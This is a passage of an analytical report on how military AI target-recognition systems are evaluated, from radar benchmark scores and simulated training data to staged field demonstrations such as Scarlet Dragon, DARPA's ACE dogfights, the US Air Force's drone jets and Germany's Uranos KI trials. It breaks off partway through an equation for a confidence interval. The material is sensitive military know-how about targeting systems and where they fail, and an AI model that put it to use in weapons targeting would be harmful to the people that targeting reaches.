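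Shaya's result seems to contradict Belloni's, because a network that saw only a square around each MSTAR vehicle still scored 98.5 per cent. The results probably differ because Shaya also blanked out the surroundings during training, so the network had to learn from what was left, while Belloni's network had trained on whole images. The vehicle and the ground right beside it contain enough information for a near-perfect score, but ordinary training does not force a network to rely on them. The blanking itself may also have caused part of the fall to 33 per cent in Belloni's test, because a black surround was new to the network. Replacing the clutter with other clutter is closer to moving the tank to another field. When Geng and colleagues replaced it, accuracy fell to between 50 and 60 per cent, some 40 points or more below the usual score.

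### Moving the vehicles somewhere else

Liu's team, at China's National University of Defense Technology, built the ATRNet-STAR dataset to replace MSTAR. A drone carried a radar over civilian vehicles in a city, at a factory, in a wood, on sandstone and on bare soil. The project took almost two years. Liu and colleagues give the dataset's size as 194,324 images, but Shaya uses 97,375, pointing out that the larger figure counts every image twice, in two geometric versions.

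Newer radar collections serve other purposes. *XuanJian-DINOSAR* (2026) lists RSAR, which has 95,842 images but only six broad classes of object, and FAIR-CSAR, whose resolution of 1 to 5 metres is too coarse to tell one truck from another. *CrossEarth-SAR* (2026) sets 22 tests on regions, radar bands and other conditions absent from the algorithm's training data, but the task is to map land cover. In November 2026, ATRNet-STAR was still the largest public set of radar vehicle images that Shaya knew of.

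Its standard test divides all the images at random, 70 per cent for training and 30 per cent for testing. Each extended test changes one condition between training and testing. Liu and colleagues tried ten algorithms, including SARATR-X, which had first been trained on other radar images, and ConvNeXt, a widely used image network. The table shows the percentage of test images that each identified correctly.

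| Change between training and test | ConvNeXt | SARATR-X | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random division) | 96.0 | 96.4 | 96.4 |
| Radar band, from X to the higher-frequency Ku | 88.4 | 89.2 | 89.2 |
| Polarisation, the orientation of the radio waves | 83.1 | 84.6 | 84.6 |
| Downward angle, from 15° to 30°, 45° and 60° | 43.1 | 39.9 | 43.1 |
| Side of the vehicle facing the radar | 21.1 | 26.4 | 29.0 |
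| Scene, from open ground to city, factory and wood | 16.5 | 19.5 | 33.6 |

SARATR-X lost 7 points when the radar band changed and 77 points when the scene changed. The size of the gap therefore depends mostly on what changes, so a single figure for an algorithm's gap means little without that information.

Two features of the benchmark complicate the comparison. The standard test allows 68,091 training images and the extended tests only 19,000 to 28,000, so some of each drop comes from having less training data. Smaller training sets cannot explain most of the drop for a new scene, because the algorithms had similarly small sets in the band test and still did well. The 96 per cent is also inflated. Shaya notes that images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates and that a random split puts them in both the training and test sets, so a network can score well partly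 by memorising them.

Shaya's own version of the scene test avoids the difference in training size. The same network scored 96.8 per cent on images of the open-ground scenes held back from training and 22.8 per cent on the city, factory and wood scenes, a gap of 74 points. With the vehicles blanked out, it scored 75.6 per cent in the familiar scenes and 6.9 per cent in the new ones, so background clues that had helped a great deal were almost useless once the scene changed.

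More images of the same kind do little to close the larger gaps. Shaya trained ConvNeXt on 230 images per vehicle type, all at 15 degrees, and it scored 54.6 per cent at 30 degrees and 22.4 per cent at 60. Liu's team trained the same model on more than twice as many images at 15 degrees. Its accuracy was almost 9 percentage points higher than Shaya's at 30 degrees, but slightly lower at 60 degrees, at 21.3 per cent. The training methods also differed, so this is only a rough comparison.

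These are all laboratory scores. The team parked the vehicles itself, kept them apart, and flew mostly at night in light wind without rain. Buildings or trees hid some vehicles too heavily for the team to label them, so the scores leave out the hardest cases. A field trial with the same radar could easily produce lower scores.

### Does a held-out place predict the next one?

A developer who cannot test in the field can at least hold back all the images from one site, sensor or season and test on those. This removes the near-duplicates and much of the benefit of background clues. The scores from Liu and colleagues allow a partial check of whether the result predicts performance at another site.

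In the scene test, the same four algorithms took the top four places, in the same order, in the city, at the factory and in the wood. A buyer who tested only in the city would therefore have picked the best algorithm for the wood. A buyer who relied on the standard test would have picked a worse one, because that test ranked the four fifth, seventh, ninth and sixth out of ten. Lekhak and colleagues found a similar change in the top-ranked detector when they tested landmine detectors in two countries.

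The standard test was a better guide to performance under some other changes. Its two leaders, SARATR-X and ConvNeXt, also took the top two places when the band, the polarisation or the downward angle changed. One likely reason is that the training and test images in those tests come from the same scenes, so an algorithm that relies on the background can still do so. A small gap on a new sensor over familiar ground therefore doesn't show that the algorithm will work with that sensor somewhere else.

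Predicting the actual score is harder than predicting the order. HDANet, the winner in the scene test, fell only from 33.7 per cent in the city to 27.6 per cent in the wood, while SARATR-X fell from 20.4 per cent to 2.7 per cent. Results also vary with how a team trains the same algorithm. Liu's ConvNeXt scored 4.2 per cent in the wood, while Shaya's scored 20.0 per cent on the same division of the data. Across the new scenes, Shaya's ConvNeXt beat SARATR-X, but Liu's lost to it. Testing at a held-out site can separate algorithms that perform very differently, but it is a poor way to choose between close rivals.

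The choice of what to hold out also affects which algorithm performs best. None of the ten algorithms came first in every extended test. Two of the three leaders in the scene test use the phase of the radar echo as well as its brightness, which seems to help them separate vehicles from clutter. But phase is also sensitive to the angle and the sensor, and both algorithms did badly when those changed. Testers therefore have to decide which change the force is most likely to face. They are also limited to conditions for which somebody has already collected data, so they cannot use ATRNet-STAR, for example, to test how an algorithm would perform in winter.

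Forecasting comes closest to working for viewing angle, because it is a number the operator knows in advance. Shaya found that accuracy fell steadily with distance from the nearest training angle, but only on average. At 15 degrees, average accuracy was 57 per cent, but individual results ranged from 37 to 73 per cent, and steep angles were the hardest. An operator could use the averages to judge when to distrust the algorithm, but not to promise a commander a particular hit rate.

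### Simulated targets and simulated weather

Simulation can supply images that nobody has collected. The usual test is to train a network on simulated radar images and score it on real ones. *Matching Component Analysis for Transfer Learning* (2019) cites early scores of only 24 and 55 per cent on SAMPLE, a US Air Force collection that pairs real images of ten vehicles with simulated ones. Inkawhich and colleagues later reached almost 95 per cent on the same collection.

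That success depended heavily on how closely the simulations matched the real vehicles. SAMPLE's makers had adjusted their computer models to fit the actual tanks and trucks in the real images, which no one could do for an enemy vehicle seen for the first time. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) made the test slightly less favourable by using models of two vehicles, the T-72 and the BMP-2, that did not match the real ones exactly, and by no longer lining up the targets perfectly between simulated and real images. The best score for the published methods fell from about 90 per cent to 49, although most of the simulated images still matched their vehicles. Shifting the training images at random raised it to 66. These changes did not address another weakness in SAMPLE. According to *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024), its simulated vehicles stand on a uniform rough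 surface that reflects radar noticeably differently from real ground.

Newer work uses a harder and fairer set-up. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (Camus, Monteux and colleagues, 2026) used ready-made 3D models from the internet with generic materials, and did not adjust them to fit the test vehicles. The team, which includes two employees of the French defence procurement agency, used a simulator that produced 21,600 images in under ten minutes on one graphics card. During training they randomly varied the clutter, noise, resolution and position of the target. The resulting networks correctly identified 86 per cent of real MSTAR images.

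This is 13 points below the 99 per cent that networks reach after training on real MSTAR images, but the lower score may be more informative. A network trained only on random clutter could not have learned the grass in MSTAR's field, so it must have relied mainly on the vehicles to score 86 per cent. Nobody has published a comparison of the two kinds of network on images from a new field.

Testers can also simulate the conditions instead of the target. The Pentagon's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) offers free software for this. One of its tools, the Natural Robustness Toolkit, alters copies of stored images to imitate haze, blur or a different camera, and the tester scores the algorithm again on the copies. This costs little and can find a weakness before anyone pays for a flight. If light haze halves an algorithm's recall on the test images, its developers need to improve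 it regardless of the weather in the field.

A good score on the altered copies is weaker evidence, because it depends on how well the software imitates the real effect. For example, researchers usually simulate a partly hidden vehicle in radar images by setting some of the pixels to zero. This resembles the shadow of a building, which removes echoes. But Liu and colleagues show with real images that trees close to a vehicle add their own echoes on top of the vehicle's. An algorithm could therefore pass the simulated test and still fail when a real vehicle is close to trees.

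Few studies have checked a simulated change against real images. Camus and colleagues did so on a small scale, simulating the same vehicles on 30 ground surfaces because radar waves bounce between a vehicle and the ground beneath it. When they trained networks on one surface at a time, the choice of surface changed accuracy on real images by more than 4 percentage points. Training on all 30 together gave 87 per cent accuracy. The simulated surface therefore made a meaningful difference on real images, though a small one compared with the losses from a new scene. There appears to be no public comparison of the scores JATIC's tools forecast with the same algorithms' later performance in the field.

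### Warnings and stated limits

A force that cannot predict how well an algorithm will perform in unfamiliar conditions may still be able to detect those conditions. The Air Force program showed that the algorithm's own confidence is not enough for this, so the force needs a monitor that checks for unfamiliar data. Hodge and colleagues want developers to include such monitoring in the safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe to use in a stated environment. An alert is then evidence that an assumption in the argument may no longer hold, and someone has to decide how to respond.

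A force could also run the monitor before fielding, on unlabelled images from the new region. This would show how unfamiliar the region is, but not how many errors to expect. In the ATRNet-STAR tests, a new radar band changes the images and lowers SARATR-X's score by 7 points, while a new scene lowers it by 77. If the monitor correctly flagged both changes but gave equally strong alarms, a commander would not know whether to ground the system. To predict errors from the alarms, testers would need labelled images from several new places, which they could use to measure accuracy directly.

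The least technical remedy is to state the operating envelope with every performance claim. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, using self-driving cars as an example. California collects reports of how often test cars had to hand over to a human driver. Readers use these reports to rank companies, although the companies drive on different roads and the state does not intend the reports for comparison. Raw crash counts have a similar flaw, because a company that drives more miles has more chances to crash. Lin and colleagues propose that anyone making a comparative claim should state which ability it concerns, how often the system had the chance to fail, where it operated and how the data were produced.

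The same rule would suit a target detector. "Ninety-five per cent recall" would become, for example, 95 per cent of unconcealed launchers, on dry summer ground, from one named sensor at 30 to 45 degrees, in a collection where one image in five shows a launcher. The paper presents an argument but no experiment, and a stated envelope does not predict performance outside it. But stating the envelope does make the Air Force's mistake harder to repeat. If "one sensor, one missile, oblique view" had been written next to the original score, a planner would have known that nobody had tested the program on overhead images.

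### The claim that 50 to 85 per cent fail

Courtney Crosby of the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton gave a much larger failure figure in a talk on 29 November 2021 at I/ITSEC, a military training and simulation conference in Orlando. Shephard Media reported Crosby as saying that between 50 and 85 per cent of all AI programmes fail in combat zones even when their algorithms succeeded in testing or in the laboratory. The talk was probably a tutorial on moving AI "from the Lab to the Real World", which the I/ITSEC (2021) programme lists for that day. Crosby blamed a habit of treating AI as a technical problem and neglecting the mission it has to fit into.

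Crosby had spent several years deployed with US combatant commands, according to Potomac Officers Club's *Dr. Courtney Crosby*, and may have been speaking from experience. But the published account of the talk cites no data set and does not list the programmes or define failure.

Both ends of the range resemble figures already circulating about business. Gartner (2018), a research firm, predicted that 85 per cent of AI projects would "deliver erroneous outcomes" through 2022 because of bias in data, algorithms or teams. A later white paper turned this forecast into the statement that 85 per cent of AI projects fail, although a project can produce an erroneous outcome without failing. An article from the International Institute for Analytics traced the statement back to Gartner, found no data behind it, and reported that nobody had measured the failure rate in even a systematic sample of AI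 projects.

The 50 per cent figure may come from a survey of 2,473 organisations by another research firm, IDC. A quarter of them reported a failure rate of "up to 50%", according to the release that EMSNow published. That is very different from half of all projects failing, and the release doesn't mention combat. No record shows that Crosby took the numbers from either firm. A newer figure, 80 per cent, is often attributed to the research organisation RAND, but ITPro makes clear that RAND was citing other people's estimates. For its own study, RAND interviewed 65 experts about the causes of failure.

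Booz Allen might have been able to supply better evidence. Escaravage (2022), then head of the firm's analytics practice, mentions its experience with more than 150 federal AI projects but gives no failure rate for them. Escaravage complains that too many applications stay in the laboratory as pilots, which is a different problem from Crosby's, that of programs failing in a combat zone. Both worked for Booz Allen, which sells help with the problems they described.

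No public data support the range of 50 to 85 per cent. Even a sound figure would not measure the gap, because a detector that loses 20 points of recall in the field can still be useful, and one that loses none can fail because the unit never switches it on.

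## How is a demonstration phase staged, and what is each stage meant to catch?

A staged demonstration phase makes conditions realistic a few at a time, so a fall in performance has only a few possible causes. If an army sent a new vehicle detector straight to a large exercise and it missed half the vehicles, the engineers would not know whether to blame the weather, a hot processor, the other side's camouflage or an operator who had stopped looking at the screen. The Air Force's missile-finding program left the same kind of doubt, because several conditions changed at once. Staging also catches some faults with much less effort, because replaying a recording takes a computer and an afternoon, while an exercise can take hundreds of soldiers.

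Programmes divide the stages differently. A full series for a vehicle detector on a small reconnaissance drone could have five.

### Five stages for a drone's vehicle detector

The first stage is replay, in which engineers run the software on recordings from field flights that its developers have never seen. The sensor, landscape and weather are real, so replay can catch covariate shifts and a reliance on familiar backgrounds. Whole flights make a better test than selected pictures because they include long stretches of empty ground, where false alarms lower precision. A camera that takes 10 pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour. If nearly all of them are empty, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent means about 36 false alarms an hour.

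Replay is much less useful for software that steers an aircraft, because a recording cannot respond to the software's decisions. If the software turns left, the footage still shows the view straight ahead. Developers of such software therefore rely more on simulation, in which the view changes with every turn.

The second stage is simulation with real hardware attached, called hardware-in-the-loop testing. The drone's own processor, autopilot and radio sit on a bench while another computer feeds them artificial sensor data. This can catch delays, overheating, mismatched units between two programs, and errors introduced when engineers shrank the model to fit the drone. Replaying the field recordings on the drone's processor is also useful, since any difference from the earlier answers must come from the hardware or the smaller model. A fully simulated run usually comes first. Shield AI's *Autonomy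 for the World* describes three phases of testing before its software flies a real aircraft, beginning with a purely digital one.

Testers can also mix real and simulated elements in one flight. In December 2025, Shield AI's Hivemind software flew two of the US Navy's BQM-177A jet drones over a sea range in California. According to ASDNews (2026), the jets defended patrol positions alongside a virtual F-18 against simulated opponents. The aerodynamics were real and there was no danger of hitting an opponent. But the opponents could do only what their programmers had provided for, and no sensor had to find them.

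In the third stage, a range trial, the drone flies over real vehicles. The camera now shakes, and heat and dust blur the view. The testers know where every vehicle is, so they can count the ones the detector misses, which is much harder in later stages. They can also change one condition at a time, for example by flying lower on one pass and partly covering a truck on the next. However, no opponent is trying to hide the vehicles, and everyone involved knows there is something to find.

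A troop exercise adds ordinary users and an opposing force that tries to avoid detection. It can show whether operators ignore alarms, whether the interface slows them down, and how easily an opponent can deceive the detector, as in the story of the Marines and DARPA's Squad X robot. To find out whether the detector helps, testers can have one unit search with it and another without it, then swap the two.

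The last stage is limited use on a real deployment. Analysts go on searching by their existing method, and nobody acts on the detector's alarms alone. The opponent, the terrain and the rarity of targets now match those of the operation, so this stage can reveal unexpected vehicles and slow changes in the data. Its weakness is that nobody knows where all the targets are. If analysts confirm 40 vehicles by their usual method and the detector had flagged 36 of them, its recall on those vehicles is 90 per cent, but that figure leaves out any vehicles that both missed.

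| Stage | What to record | What should stop progress |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of field recordings | Sensor, place, date and weather; every alarm and its confidence; every target that people can find in the recording | Recall or false alarms per hour outside the agreed limit in any condition the unit expects |
| Simulation with real hardware | Time from image to alarm; processor temperature; lost images; differences from the desk version's answers | Late alarms; targets lost in the move to the drone's processor; a failed emergency shutdown |
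| Range trial | Position of every vehicle, found or missed; height, angle and weather on each pass; passes over empty ground | Recall far below the replay result for no known reason; a breach of a safety limit |
| Troop exercise | Every alarm and the operator's response; the opposing force's positions and disguises; help from the developer's engineers | No advantage over units without the detector; a cheap trick that defeats it repeatedly |
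| Limited use beside the existing method | Each method's answers before its users see the other's; later confirmation; software version | Misses of targets that the existing method finds; an unexplained rise in alarms |

Sponsors need to write down the limits before each trial, because after an expensive exercise they may be tempted to accept whatever happened as good enough. They also need to repeat earlier stages whenever the developers change the software, because a correction for haze might lower recall in clear weather. Engineers can replay recordings overnight, which makes this repetition affordable.

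### Scarlet Dragon: the same stages every few months

The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps has gone through a similar sequence many times. In late 2020 it began a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which soldiers practise finding targets, choosing among them and assigning them to firing units. The exercises shaped the Maven Smart System, software that gathers sensor data, runs detection algorithms on it and passes proposed targets up the chain of command for approval. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a Georgetown University study, describes the work based on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors and a visit to a development exercise in June 2023.

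The target in the first exercise was a single inflatable tank in the open at the corps's base in North Carolina. An algorithm helped soldiers find it in commercial satellite images, and a Marine missile system then hit it. Brigadier General John Cogbill recalled in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* that passing the target's data to the Marines took 743 minutes. After several years of further exercises, the same step took less than a minute.

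The first exercise was useful mainly as a test of the connection between the Army and the Marines, which proved very slow. It was a weak test of target recognition because it used only one target, without camouflage. That target was an inflatable tank, a standard kind of decoy. In a war, the detection that counted as a success in North Carolina would have been a mistake if the enemy had put the tank there to attract a missile.

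Later work ran in 90-day cycles of development, testing, feedback and release, timed to coincide with exercises. According to Probasco, the exercises began with basic simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. The managers sometimes gave several companies the same task, such as computer vision, and compared the results. They also hired a separate firm, MORSE Corporation, to test the software continuously. The developers' engineers worked beside the soldiers, teaching them the system and collecting complaints. This helped the engineers fix faults quickly, but a unit's performance with this help is weak evidence of how well another unit would manage without it.

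During the exercises, soldiers noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed. It still worked, but they thought it could do better, so they worked with the developers to improve it for a range of weather conditions. A single demonstration in fine weather would not have revealed the problem. Operators also learned to switch algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. Probasco gives no figures for the loss or the recovery, so the episode is good evidence that the exercises could reveal a weather problem, but not of its size. Soldiers are also more likely to notice false alarms than missed targets, because the screen shows nothing when the algorithm misses a target.

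The best-known figures from the series date from October 2021. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the corps's work on AI-enabled targeting, described a recent test at an online event covered by Air & Space Forces Magazine. The AI alone had a precision of 44 per cent, and people alone reached about 85 per cent. When the AI suggested where to look and people checked its suggestions, precision exceeded 95 per cent. The time fell from more than 320 minutes to about an hour, because analysts no longer had to search 700 square kilometres of imagery themselves.

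At 44 per cent precision, 56 of every 100 alarms are false. If the 95 per cent is also a precision figure, and the analysts kept all 44 correct alarms, they let through only about two of the false ones. As in the missile-site search, people who could check each suggestion quickly made good use of an unreliable detector. But O'Callaghan described the 95 per cent as "our capabilities to identify what to look for", which may be a different measure from precision. The account does not give recall or the number of targets or analysts. Recall matters because analysts can find targets the AI missed only if they also search where it raised no alarm.

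Lieutenant General Michael Kurilla, the corps commander when the series began, judged progress by how efficiently the corps handled targets rather than by software milestones. Probasco reports that about 20 people using the system matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. That compares an exercise with a real war, though, and it concerns only efficiency. A corps can pass on targets faster every year without detecting them more accurately, so a demonstration phase has to measure both speed and accuracy.

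### From simulated dogfights to a real fighter

Developers have to do more of the early testing of flying software in simulation, because a bad decision in the air can destroy an aircraft. DARPA began its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme in 2019 to build trust in software that could fight at close range. In August 2020 it held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which programs flew simulated F-16s against one another. The winner then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), by one of the competing teams, explains that DARPA chose the dogfight because human pilots, too, must master its basic manoeuvres before more complicated missions.

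The programs, usually called agents, learned by reinforcement learning. An agent tries out manoeuvres in simulation, receives a numerical reward for good results, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to them. How well this works depends on the quality of the simulation and the reward. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, ACE's manager, said the agents consistently beat human pilots in simulation, but the simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the developers added such rules before the live flights. Some of the simulated victories may therefore have depended on turns that would have damaged a real F-16.

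The agents also knew exactly where their opponent was throughout the 2020 trials. A pilot in a real dogfight has to keep the other aircraft in sight, and can easily lose track of it.

ACE followed much the same order as the drone example. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a build-up from full simulation to simulation with real hardware, and then to live flight. DARPA had also planned a phase with smaller aircraft but skipped it, which saved a year or more, according to its *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

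The team could fly software whose behaviour in the air was still uncertain because its test aircraft, the X-62A, had safeguards. The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. A safety pilot is always on board and can disconnect the test system. Calspan's *X-62A completes first successful VSS flight* explains that the aircraft can also disconnect the test system automatically if it detects unsafe commands.

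Between 1 and 16 December 2022, agents from ACE and a related Air Force programme made 12 flights in a real aircraft against simulated opponents. Engineers could swap one agent for another in minutes, and the Air Force team could revise an agent and fly it again within hours, according to AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory. Hefron reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". DARPA did not publish how large the differences were.

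Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights, an average of about 4,800 lines per flight. Kohler appears to include the dogfights in the 21 flights, whereas Air & Space Forces Magazine puts all 21 before them. Either way, the software on the last flight was very different from the software on the first. Such changes are normal and useful in development, but they mean the flights should not be treated as 21 trials of one product.

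In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16 for the first time. The team started with defensive manoeuvres, moved to attacks, and finished with head-on encounters in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet (about 600 metres) of each other. The safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights. This is evidence that the agents could fly safely near another aircraft under the agreed rules, but not that they could win. The Air Force has kept the outcomes secret, so the public cannot compare them with the run of victories in simulation.

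Even then, the agent did not have to find its opponent. Pods on both aircraft exchanged their positions by data link, as Hefron explained in TWZ's *Next big challenge for AI dogfighting is keeping track of enemies*. Hefron said these data were noisier than those in a simulation, but a real enemy would not transmit its position. Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the test pilot school, defended the arrangement as a way to isolate one variable before adding the next, and said the team had still found "many deviations" from the simulations. Isolating variables was sound test practice, but it meant that the dogfights provided almost no evidence that the agent could keep track of an enemy, which Hefron had expected from the start to be a challenge.

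### Training for the difference, then adding a sensor

One remedy is to vary the simulations in which agents train, which should prepare them better for the real aircraft. Have Remy, a 2025 project by Lockheed Martin and students at the test pilot school, trained agents to dodge missiles in simplified simulations whose details changed at random. First Lieutenant James Wang, a flight test engineer on the project, told Aerospace America that the hope was for the real F-16's behaviour to fall within the range of variations the agents had practised.

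The best of several dozen agents advanced from low- to medium- to high-fidelity simulation, and at least five reached the aircraft. They made about half a dozen flights in autumn 2025, again against simulated missiles. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points, or separate planned trials, within those flights. The agents mostly behaved as expected. Once, though, to go left, an agent rolled right and pushed the nose down, which lifted the crew out of their seats. A human pilot would normally bank left and pull back on the stick. Wang, who was in the front seat for one of the flights, called the manoeuvre "extremely nauseating", though it would matter less in an aircraft with nobody on board.

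Lockheed Martin's engineers could reproduce in simulation what they had seen in the air, and tested corrections within hours. They also tried monitoring algorithms that compare an agent's behaviour in flight with its behaviour in simulation. The participants agreed that the skills had carried over to the real aircraft, and the company called the transfer robust. Neither account includes a figure for the transfer, such as the share of missiles the same agent avoided in simulation and in flight.

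The next campaign, Have Heat, replaced the data link with a real sensor. An infrared pod on the X-62A tracked a T-38 jet and fed its measurements to an agent, which steered the X-62A into position to intercept. The aircraft made 27 such intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's August announcement, *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). These flights partly tested what the 2023 dogfights had left untested. However, the company does not state how many attempts failed or whether the T-38 tried to escape. An intercept is also easier than a dogfight, in which the opponent can pass out of the sensor's view within seconds. The Air Force next plans to add a radar so that researchers can test agents on two kinds of sensor together, according to Military Aerospace's *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed*.

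The Air Force has begun buying uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly alongside its fighters. The two types are General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. Singsit (2026), in *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*, reports that their weapons tests began with inert missiles that stayed attached to the aircraft and progressed gradually to live firings. The YFQ-44A fired a live missile in July 2026, and on 30 November the Air Force announced that the YFQ-42A had also done so, from its internal weapons bay. Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, reports that the target was digital. The shot therefore tested whether the missile would leave the bay safely and work with the aircraft's systems, not whether the aircraft could recognise an enemy.

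In October 2026 an F-22 pilot gave broad tactical orders to one YFQ-44A drone, and the drone's software worked out how to carry them out. The combat tasks were simulated. Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* notes that the Air Force disclosed neither the manoeuvres nor the software. A harder trial is due in December, when the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A are to join crewed fighters in Emerald Flag, an exercise in Florida. According to *Τα μη επανδρωμένα μαχητικά YFQ-42A και YFQ-44A της USAF* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026), an article in a Greek aviation magazine, it will be the first large exercise for either aircraft.

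ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* reports that both companies won production contracts in June. That was before the missile shots, the F-22 flight and the exercise. General Atomics has started production at its own financial risk while the government settles the funding, according to Airforce Technology's *USAF receives FQ-42 Vengeance as CCA programme advances*. The later trials can still change the software, the tactics and the size of future orders, but they come too late to inform the first decision to buy. An early order is less risky for the airframe than for autonomy software that has yet to face a large exercise. General Atomics' airframe, for example, had been flying since August 2025.

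### Germany tests two systems before choosing one

Germany is buying an AI surveillance system, Uranos KI, and will make its final choice after the trials. The system is meant to combine data from drones, ground sensors, robots and cameras into one picture of a large area on NATO's eastern flank. Its first user will be the German brigade in Lithuania. Airbus and the drone maker Quantum Systems form one team, and the software company Helsing leads the other, which includes the robot maker ARX Robotics.

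Each team is to supply four complete systems, and the armed forces will test them in parallel over several years before deciding which to buy in quantity. United Networker's *Verteidigungsministerium vergibt KI-Auftrag an Airbus und Helsing* puts the contracts at about 55.8 million euros for the Airbus team and 80.4 million for Helsing, with options for more. Parliament then gave its approval in December 2025, and *Germany approves procurement projects, plans AI reconnaissance system* (Fitzmaurice, 2025) confirms the purchase of eight systems from two manufacturers.

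The two contracts together cost much more than the project's original estimate of about 80 million euros, which *Fünf Unternehmen bewerben sich um geheimes Bundeswehr-KI-Projekt* (2025) reported in the spring of 2025. At that time five companies were bidding, and the brigade was to receive the system from 2026. That date has slipped. In September 2026 the armed forces were testing both teams' solutions and planned to give a first version to two combat battalions by the middle of 2027, according to Kurs' *German army preparing to introduce dozens of AI systems from 2027*.

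The extra money pays for a comparison that the companies' own figures could not provide. Each company can choose test images that suit its software, and the radar tests by Liu and colleagues showed how much a ranking can change when the scene changes. In Lithuania both systems can search the same forest, in the same snow, for the same vehicles, though the testers would have to insist on this. If one battalion tried the Airbus system and the other tried Helsing's, a difference in the results might come from the soldiers. Having the battalions swap systems halfway through would help to separate the effect of the soldiers from that of the systems.

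A contest alone also cannot show that the winner is good enough, since both systems might do worse than an experienced reconnaissance company with ordinary drones. The brigade therefore needs to compare both with its present method and set a minimum standard below which it could reject them. Reports on the project have so far mentioned neither a standard nor any scores. The armed forces also intend to extend the winning system to other brigades, which may work in different terrain, where success in Lithuania may not carry over.

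Results from other German trials should not count towards this contest. In November 2026 troops in Lithuania tried out Helsing's Clarity, which combines sensor data and proposes actions to commanders, according to Τα Νέα's *Ο γερμανικός στρατός «ξανάρχεται»* (2026). Clarity is related to Uranos KI but is a different system. SPARTANAT's *Test of an AI-powered drone network* (2026) reports that the army has also been testing a network of reconnaissance and strike drones for the same brigade, with harder scenarios in April 2026 than in the first round in December 2025.

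### The US Army takes its drone software from soldiers to Yuma

The US Army's work on target recognition for small drones shows that the stages need not run in strict order. The Army calls the technology "aided target recognition" because the software points out possible targets and a soldier decides what to do about them. Its C5ISR Center, which researches sensors and communications, has worked with DARPA on a version for small drones since 2019.

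Soldiers of the 1st Armored Division tried it at Fort Irwin, California, during a large Army experiment called Project Convergence Capstone 5. *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (Lafontaine, 2025) reports that a drone took off, flew to the area of interest, searched it and sent back detections without further human help. The results appeared on a device that soldiers already carried. A squad leader, Sergeant Brian Ward, called the system "a game changer". This was useful evidence that soldiers wanted the system and could fit it into their work. But the article gives no count of targets found, targets missed or false alarms, and a system can impress its users while missing many targets that they never learn about.

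By late October 2026 the centre had tested the software with an operational unit and used the soldiers' comments to adapt it for new missions. According to ExecutiveGov, engineers are combining the software with a second program that lets several drones work as a team. The next step is a live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona.

Going from trials with soldiers back to a test range makes sense here because those trials involved a simpler system, and the added teaming software creates new ways to fail. Two drones may report one truck as two, for instance, or each may leave an area for the other to search. Engineers can sort out such faults more easily at a range where they know the position of every truck. The Army would then need to return the combined system to a unit, because the soldiers' earlier approval applied only to the simpler one.

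In a related two-week Army experiment at Yuma in March 2026, soldiers controlled three drones from a single point. DVIDS's *CDF CFWE tackles DDIL, Interoperability to execute Fires* adds that a participating company demonstrated the rapid development of target-recognition algorithms in the field. Yuma's clear, stable air and extremely dry climate make it well suited to flying, according to Schauer (2026) in *1st Armored Division support vital to Concept Focused Warfighting Experiment*. These conditions also limit the evidence, because a detector that does well in the Arizona desert has not been tested against fog, steady rain or trees in full leaf. The Army trains its models on images from a range of environments so that they can find camouflaged targets in poor conditions. Its engineers could check whether that has worked before deployment by running the models on recordings from wetter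 and greener places.

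## How much can a demonstration prove?

Suppose a drone makes 20 passes in the desert at Yuma, each over a different parked truck, and its software finds 18 of the trucks. The sponsor can truthfully announce a success rate of 90 per cent. A brigade that takes the drone to war may get a much lower rate, for two reasons. Twenty passes are so few that luck could have raised the score by many percentage points. The brigade may also have to search a wet forest for trucks whose crews are trying to hide them. Another thousand passes over parked trucks in the desert would remove nearly all the luck, but they still wouldn't show how well the software finds hidden trucks in a forest.

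### What 18 successes in 20 can show

Testers describe the effect of luck with a confidence interval, a range of true success rates that fit the observed result reasonably well. For small tests of detectors, *Estimating Instrument Performance* (Lu, 2020), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, recommends the exact interval or a Bayesian alternative.

The exact interval leaves out any true rate that would make the result too surprising. Its lower end is the rate at which the software would find 18 or more trucks only 2.5 per cent of the time. If p is the true rate, testers find the lower end by solving

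190 p¹⁸(1 − p)² + 20 p¹⁹(1 − p) + p²⁰ = 0.025

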